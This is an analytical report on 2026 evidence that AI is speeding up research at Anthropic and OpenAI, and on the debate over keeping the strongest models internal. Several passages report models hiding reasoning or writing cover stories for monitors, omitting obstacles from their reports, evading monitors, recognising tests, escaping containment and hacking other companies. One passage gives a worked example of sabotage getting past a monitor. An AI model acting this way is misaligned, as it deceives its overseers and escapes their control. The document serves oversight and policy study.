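OpenAI acted before it had proof partly because gathering the best evidence takes longer than launching a model. Researchers can test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. OpenAI was investing in such studies in June 2025 but did not wait for their results. It also acknowledged that its assessments relied on assumptions about weapons-making that were hard to test.

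Suppose extra filters would cost a developer and its customers $50 million in lost work, and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model had the dangerous ability. The filters are worth having if the chance that it has the ability is above 5%. Acting on a suspicion makes sense when the possible harm is this much larger than the cost. But "cannot rule out" does not specify a percentage, and a developer can rarely rule out a chance of 1%. And once models get top scores on the available tests, those tests can no longer rule the ability out. A developer might then rate every new model as dangerous, and the rating would no longer help it decide which models need the most care.

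Who is harmed by a false alarm also depends on the risk. To prevent misuse in biology, OpenAI trained its models to give the public general explanations of subjects such as virology but withhold detailed instructions. If the danger is not real, a student may be denied instructions for a harmless experiment for no reason. When the concern is what a model might do inside the company, a false alarm mostly hinders the developer's own research.

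OpenAI measured some of the effects of restricting work on Astra on 7 August 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, compares how the company allocated its processors before and after the restriction. In the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra's class had been using about a quarter of this computing, and that the total fell by about 2%.

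Acting on preliminary evidence therefore wasted very little computing that week, although the researchers presumably valued the substitute work less. The figures exclude the sharper fall in July, when OpenAI shut down and then restricted the service it used for training. They also show that a limit on one model may do little to slow a company down, because researchers can move to other models. That does not matter if the aim is to keep the one model contained, but a limit meant to give safety research time to catch up has to cover the other models too.

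### Staff surveys and counts of code

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so the company needs to know how much its models help its staff. One way it has tried to find out is by surveying them. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged the survey to be weak evidence because of its sample size, the lack of detail in its questions and the way it framed them.

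METR (2026) also published its own survey in May. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, which METR suspected was because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Respondents gave their 2025 and 2026 estimates at the same time, so their memory of 2025 may have affected the apparent growth.

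Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it doesn't measure research results. In June, Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold rise in its engineers' code overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, examined what the figure implied. Suppose that engineers once spent half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments, and that every line of code required a fixed amount of the other work. Even if writing code came to take no time, they could only double their output of code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that Anthropic's engineers now produce much more code for each hour of other work. Some of that code may not have seemed worth writing before.

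Independent surveys of staff at frontier developers are scarce. METR's survey was independent but included people outside the developers. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. The 18 respondents were forecasters, eight of them specialists in AI. Interviews that METR held at Anthropic later in 2026 come closest to independent testimony from inside a developer.

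### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing data on training, computing and unreleased models, and talking to staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

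Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model uses the scores to estimate each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty. In a simple version, a system scores 50% on a test if its ability equals the test's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. Because the scale lets researchers compare systems that took different tests, they can plot years of models on one line and measure its slope.

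*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate had been rising for weeks. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, that Anthropic's system cards had given at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. With only the public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

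The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* had suggested after the Mythos launch that such a jump might be temporary if Anthropic had used more computing power than usual. METR had access to the computing data and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that using AI in research caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes add up, AI raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7, and everything else added the remaining 0.2.

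The index itself is open to more doubt. Its units have no natural meaning, so a one-unit gain by a strong model may not represent as much progress as a one-unit gain by a weak one. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The forum post said Anthropic might optimise for the benchmarks it chooses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined an earlier speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. An index can therefore rise quickly because developers have trained for what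 it measures.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains can differ from the company's overall gain. Even if the answers were right, the company as a whole could be only twice as productive. For example, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would complete all of its work about 1.85 times as fast.

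Anthropic's threshold counts as crossed if AI doubles the rate of progress, and METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost exactly at that level. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR found that the public version of that report understated the acceleration already under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted the new findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Later in November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator to treat the threshold as crossed. The date of crossing is partly a matter of choice because the company measures this capability on a continuous scale and the measurements are so uncertain.

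Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two plausible reasons for them: the details were commercially sensitive, and they could show other developers how to go faster.

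### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measured how often its agents finished the tasks that its researchers gave them. In a November follow-up to its September report, OpenAI estimated that from March to October the share completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Because these are real assignments, they are better evidence than a benchmark of what work the company can delegate to its agents today.

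The results varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from a tenth of the total to four tenths, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to about 47% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, since people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent.

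According to the September report, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. In the same report, OpenAI said it had met its goal, announced a year earlier, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is an important part of this definition, because as late as October, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks that would take a person at most a working day.

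Usage and survey figures show that researchers value OpenAI's agents. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's people. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that such activity figures do not establish faster scientific progress.

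One of OpenAI's polls asked a question close to its High threshold for self-improvement, which describes AI as useful as a mid-career research engineer compared with 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement that same week. The poll of 28 employees measured their preferences rather than the model's effect on their work, but with such a large majority, it is hard to argue that OpenAI's best model is below the threshold.

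People still supplied most of the important ideas. When researchers in post-training and safety monitoring named key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another thought they were still better than Codex at judging which ideas mattered, but had no confidence that this would last.

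OpenAI also keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which the GPT-6.2 system card covers, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By this measure, frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, far less than the near doubling at Anthropic. However, METR compared Anthropic's models with earlier models from the same company, while the OpenAI figure is compared with another organisation's estimate for a partly overlapping period. The companies may also use different benchmarks. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic sped up more than OpenAI did.

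In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that influential forecasts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Many of these forecasts extend a METR chart of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a given reliability. Naam found that the length of the research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. Benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research often has unclear goals. This is a good objection to using a benchmark chart to predict when research will be fully automated, but it does not undermine the finding that OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

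### Pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a more basic measure of progress, the loss of the company's models on part of its own code. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

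GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. If the measure uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a model that scores 0.99 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and at 0.76 the number falls to 2.1. Pachocki wrote that when OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be.

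Loss fell much faster in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years before. Loss therefore fell by only about 0.08 in the roughly three years between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, and then by about 0.15 in 2026, a yearly rate more than five times as high. The ratio is so high largely because loss barely fell in the earlier period. OpenAI's models still improved enormously in those years through reasoning and better post-training, which this kind of loss does not measure.

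Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict, which raises the loss. If the change hid another 0.04 of improvement before 2026, the yearly rate of improvement in 2026 would be a little under four times the earlier rate, which would still be a striking acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also feared that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

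OpenAI attributed most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. METR reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Anthropic, giving AI about 80% of the credit. Both may be right, since the companies differ and METR studied benchmark scores rather than loss, but neither estimate necessarily applies to the whole industry. Pachocki expected AI's share to grow, and thought a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027.

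He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that no company would cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. One condition for crossing a limit might be having a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date. Loss is useful for this purpose because it can reveal progress even when nobody knows which new abilities to test for. But developers use different text and tokenizers, so their scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer, and reported a score of 0.819. A limit on loss would also miss a company that made a weaker base model more dangerous through further training.

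### What expected progress is used to justify

In 2025 OpenAI warned that its future models could be misused in biology and cybersecurity. In response, it adopted filters and stricter refusals for biology and planned a trusted access programme for cybersecurity. It also argued that other organisations would not all take the same precautions, and that misuse might become possible with any frontier model. On this view, one company's restrictions only delay misuse, and society should use that time for vaccines, DNA screening and software repairs. Anthropic made the same argument in April 2026 when it gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first.

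By the autumn of 2026, developers were using expected progress mainly to argue for slower development. In the spring, Pachocki was still promising big leaps after progress he considered slow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. In early September he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's (2026) Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In his November post he doubted that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining.

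In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive listed loss of control, misuse and economic disruption among the risks of AI (Amodei, 2026). Two developments had changed his mind: AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Both relate more closely to control than to misuse. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast period ends in 2027.

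Amodei proposed a three-step plan rather than a halt: outside evaluators with access like that of employees, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

Some evidence supports the premise that control is falling behind. OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A company can pause until it has built a better monitor, but it does not know how long that will take.

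A developer that expects rivals to catch up soon has a reason to equip defenders against misuse quickly, before attackers get a similar model elsewhere. For loss of control, the same expectation weakens the case for slowing down alone, because a rival may reach the dangerous abilities anyway, perhaps with fewer precautions. For this reason both Amodei and Pachocki asked for coordination, and Anthropic had already made its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

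### Statements and conduct

Companies may attract investors, reassure customers and influence government rules by describing their models as both powerful and well guarded. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic was preparing a share offering when Amodei wrote, and that xAI, whose head Elon Musk supported him, had raised $20 billion. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed with Amodei and said pacing had been a main topic at the company for weeks. Companies can agree in public without changing what they do, so their actions are better evidence.

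Anthropic's record is mixed. It carried out the one step Amodei had promised to take alone, and by 15 October six METR employees had access much like that of its own risk staff. Anthropic could require narrow redactions to METR's findings but could not veto them. Earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also took a risk in METR's earlier investigation by opening its records to people who then contradicted its August report.

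There is less evidence that Anthropic slowed down. In October, a month after the essay, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about double the old rate. It saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that forecast. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This is consistent with the essay, which asked for joint limits, but it is probably a better guide to Anthropic's plans than the essay's general call to slow down, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

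OpenAI sacrificed more for some of its caution. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and halted work on its most capable models again in September. By publishing the loss figures, it gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Anthropic published no equivalent, and Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may prevent it from doing so until a quiet period ends on 14 December. OpenAI also devoted 77% more documented working time to safety and alignment in September than in January. But its own agents had broken into another company between those months, so it had reasons to act whatever it believed about future models. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and less than a week later it proposed limits that would not yet have bound anyone.

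## November 2026: the dispute over keeping the strongest models inside the company

On 24 November 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful new models. One option discussed was to keep such models inside the company. As with Mythos Preview in April, this would guard against misuse but leave in place most of the risk from a model's own behaviour.

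### What the sources told Axios

Mills (2026), in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

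The sources said that reinforcement learning makes models more capable and therefore better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. They also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors.

People at the companies and in the wider research community were debating three options:

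- The companies could stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal deployment.
- They could sell products built on the models, for example for business, science or mathematics, without giving customers wide access to the models' full power. Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, compares this to the limited first releases of the companies' strongest cyber models.
- They could stop training new models.

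OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility started in training and covered its own use of its models. As an example of holding back, the spokesperson cited a delay to a recent model's pretraining to allow for more security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports a six-week delay of this kind, which Anthropic said was unrelated to any security incident.

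Neither company said it would stop releasing or training models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that OpenAI had begun offering a conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT only the day before.

### What anonymous testimony can establish

The interviews are good evidence of a serious disagreement, since more than two dozen people described it and neither company's published reply denied it. But they do not show how common the worry was among thousands of employees, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, although Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, in a column in the same day's Axios newsletter, wrote of two dozen researchers inside the companies and urged readers to "just believe them".

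The technical claims are harder to assess. "Difficult, if not impossible, to contain" could describe a model that once slipped through a badly configured network, or one that repeatedly defeated good defences. The sources gave no failure rates, and Mills does not say whether testers had asked the models to hide their reasoning. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could evade monitors in some tests, which makes the claims about newer models believable but does not confirm them.

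Some employees had expressed similar fears under their own names. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising very capable models, said AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His remark seems to conflict with the complaint from several of Mills's sources that executives had lost touch with the dangers, though senior researchers and executives are often different people.

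Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. Giving up the shares is a reason to think he was sincere, though it is not evidence that his fear was justified.

The concern was widespread. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a July letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, Fortune (2026) reports. Signing it does not commit anyone to the view that a particular model is too dangerous to release.

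Outside assessors may be able to check some of the claims. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo Research selected unreleased models and records of suspicious behaviour. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm. A court may also examine some of the evidence, because California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is still an allegation, and the state may be using the term more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do.

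### Why withholding may leave the danger in place

Five months before the Axios report, the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* had argued against letting internal models get far ahead of public ones. It appeared on a blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Combined with later evidence, the argument runs as follows:

1. Withholding a model keeps it from most people who would misuse it, provided the company can keep it secure. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how developers protect their models, cites reports that unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.
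2. The company's staff and research agents go on using the model, which may have wider permissions there than any customer would grant. The company may also keep versions without refusals, or versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.
3. The model helps build its successor. If it is misaligned and does most of the research, it could influence the successor's goals. A safety check before the successor's public release would then come too late.
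4. Outside researchers can study only weaker models, and most defenders must prepare for attacks without the best tool. Governments and the public may also underestimate what AI can do.
5. The company's internal models continue to improve. The gap between internal and public models grows, and the next release brings a larger jump in ability.

The essay therefore recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The author calls this recommendation tentative and says delays may still help if they lead to limits on internal use.

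The record since 2019 supports the first two steps well. The third is a forecast, which the author illustrates with *AI 2027*. In that scenario, an AI called Agent-4 automates research and builds a misaligned successor. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind their 2026 models, so the third step had not yet happened. A company can partly address the fourth step by giving selected outsiders access, but the author argues that full release reveals more about a model's abilities and makes more people aware of them.

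The gap between internal and public access has varied. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the public got Fable 5, a successor with filters, fifteen weeks later. The government widened the gap again in June. *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's models after Amazon researchers described a jailbreak that made Fable 5 produce exploit code. Because Anthropic could not check its customers' citizenship at scale, everyone lost access for 19 days. The order addressed misuse, but the essay suggests it might also have delayed internal use, though not development.

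### The case for each policy

Withholding a model to give defenders time makes the most sense when attackers can use a new ability faster than others can repair the damage. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the average time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. Repairs often take much longer than 10 hours, so giving only defenders the model for a time could prevent many attacks. Defenders can use that time to find flaws. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI limited to approved security customers, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

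The AI Futures essay accepts part of this argument. Its author thinks delay probably helps against misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over one to five years and is probably harmful after that. The author also considers permanently keeping public models well behind the ones defenders have. This might work, but it would be expensive, would require great discipline and could end in a dangerous jump if the public models suddenly caught up. It would also leave the developer to decide who counts as a defender, which critics had objected to in Project Glasswing.

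The author judged the risk of catastrophe from models at Mythos' level to be quite low, and thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. The author expects more serious trade-offs with the stronger models of November, so this judgement does not automatically apply to them. The trade-offs also differ between biology and cybersecurity. Attackers may have a greater advantage in biology, but refusals there can block dangerous help without hindering defenders as much.

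People who favour steady release argue that society adapts better to many small improvements than to one large one. Release also gives more defenders access to the model and lets more people notice its faults. A developer's own tests are a poor substitute for this wider use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarises a December article in which OpenAI explains that fixed tests cover only known problems, and that models may recognise the tests and adjust their answers. Release exposes a model to unfamiliar users, instructions and tools.

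Wide access also spreads power. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented wide access as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. But releasing a model also helps rivals with their AI research, which the AI Futures author considers plausibly the biggest downside of release. Limiting requests about frontier model development, as Anthropic does, might reduce that downside.

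Restricting internal deployment as strictly as release follows from Anthropic's remark about internal models. If a model isn't safe enough for customers, it needs an equally good safety argument before it gets access to the company's training systems. OpenAI's review before staff use is a step in this direction. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that any internal model riskier than the company's best public model should get stronger security by default, enough to stop most operations by leading state-level attackers. According to the paper, developers can now probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not national intelligence services.

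The same essay also recommends that companies keep a full list of their internal models and screen every one. Otherwise, a version made for a small research project might never be tested for dangerous capabilities, because nobody plans to release it. The main drawback of strict internal rules is that staff lose time and tools. The company may also lose a chance to observe the model. OpenAI, for example, discovered some of its long-running model's worst behaviors during limited internal use. The AI Futures essay favors gaining this experience in settings less sensitive than AI research.

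The argument for stopping training begins with a weakness in the other three policies, which all rely on people being able to tell whether a model is safe. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to deceive them, and that many existing safeguards would then stop working. Filters and vetting can still obstruct a human attacker then, but reviewing the model's behaviour might be useless. The AI Futures author adds that a model too dangerous to deploy at all may also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

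OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something less drastic. According to InfoCom, they want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which companies could raise as confidence in safety methods grows. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Their text does not settle how the limits would be enforced. Without enforcement, if one company stopped alone, less careful rivals would continue, a problem Anthropic had raised in February.

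### The view that the alarm is overstated

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, had rejected similar warnings in September, two months before the Axios interviews.

In *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang attributes the Hugging Face attack to two engineering failures, saying OpenAI needed first to isolate its agents properly and then to teach them which ways of reaching a goal were off limits. He expects safety work to grow as the industry matures. He says Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI developers put 80% into capability. He supports outside safety auditors and thinks the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

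Sacks told CBS that the warnings were "becoming a panic" and that developers had a duty to make their products safe or step aside for people who could. In a post reproduced in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, he also wrote that he would support a company's decision to slow down if the unreleased models were frightening enough, and that it didn't need anyone's permission or an exemption from competition law to do so. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that he was right about this, although its rivals kept working during them.

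Both men suspected the companies' motives. Sacks thought they wanted to form a cartel, and Huang said that AI leaders "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models, but his argument about engineering still deserves an answer.

Many of the known incidents support that argument, because they involved faults that companies can fix, such as an accidental internet connection or missing monitoring. But an OpenAI model in training escaped in September, after two months of repairs. Better isolation also does not make a model's reasoning easier to read. Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, but past incidents cannot support that figure. Sacks was more careful about the evidence and admitted, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

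His and Huang's advice is stricter than their confidence suggests. Following the advice "Don't ship the product" would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but Huang also said that if laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Huang expects containment to work, while the most worried insiders do not.

### A model strong in both hacking and AI research

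Suppose a developer finishes a model that can break into well-defended systems and do much of the work of an AI researcher. The developer would be tempted to use it for research inside the company, even though its hacking ability would make public release risky.

This example starts with hacking and uses invented numbers. The model could exploit 1,000 flaws in important software. Defenders repair 150 a month if only vetted defenders have the model, and 300 a month if everyone has it. The table counts flaw-months, and one flaw-month is one flaw that attackers could exploit for a month. If a rival releases an equally good model, the developer releases its own the same day.

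| What happens | Open flaws when attackers get the ability | Repairs a month from then on | Flaw-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model at once | 1,000 | 300 | About 1,670 |
| It withholds the model, and a rival catches up after four months | 400 | 300 | About 270 |
| It withholds the model, and a rival catches up after one month | 850 | 300 | About 1,200 |
| It withholds the model, but attackers steal a copy on the first day | 1,000 | 150 | About 3,330 |

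In the first row, repairs take three and a third months, with an average of 500 flaws open. Withholding cuts exposure by 84% if the rival needs four months, but by only 28% if it needs one month. If attackers already have a copy, withholding doubles exposure because it slows only the defenders. The example treats all flaws as equally harmful, and the result also depends on how much faster repairs become with wider access.

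These figures exclude what the model does inside the company. Suppose it attempts serious sabotage ten times during its research in the four months that the company withholds it. If a monitor has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. At 90%, the chance is about 65%. But if the model has learned to write convincing cover stories, the attempts aren't independent, and all ten might succeed.

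| Position | Advice for this model | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Give defenders time | Let vetted defenders use it first, and release it later with filters | Rivals and thieves will not get the same ability for several months |
| Release steadily | Release it with filters before using it for the company's own AI research | Wide access helps defence more than attack, and the filters hold |
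| Restrict internal use | Keep it away from training systems until it passes a review as strict as the one for release | Tests and monitors can show when the model is safe enough |
| Stop training | Lock away the weights and train no stronger model | Monitoring cannot be trusted, and rivals will stop too or are far behind |
| Huang and Sacks | Fix containment, release the model when it is ready and continue development | Ordinary engineering can keep the model contained |

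Some of the policies can be combined. A developer could give the model to vetted defenders and keep it out of its own AI research, which would address both misuse and the most dangerous internal use. But the developer would give up much of the model's value for research, and would need rivals to be slow or equally careful. Steady release and strict internal review conflict more directly when the tests are inconclusive, because under steady release the developer would put the model into ordinary use to learn more, while under strict review it would wait.

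GPT-6.2 Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement, comes close to this case. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI combined steady release and limits on misuse with some precautions for internal work, where its controls were similar to those for customers. He doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI's choice relied heavily on monitors that the model could sometimes evade.
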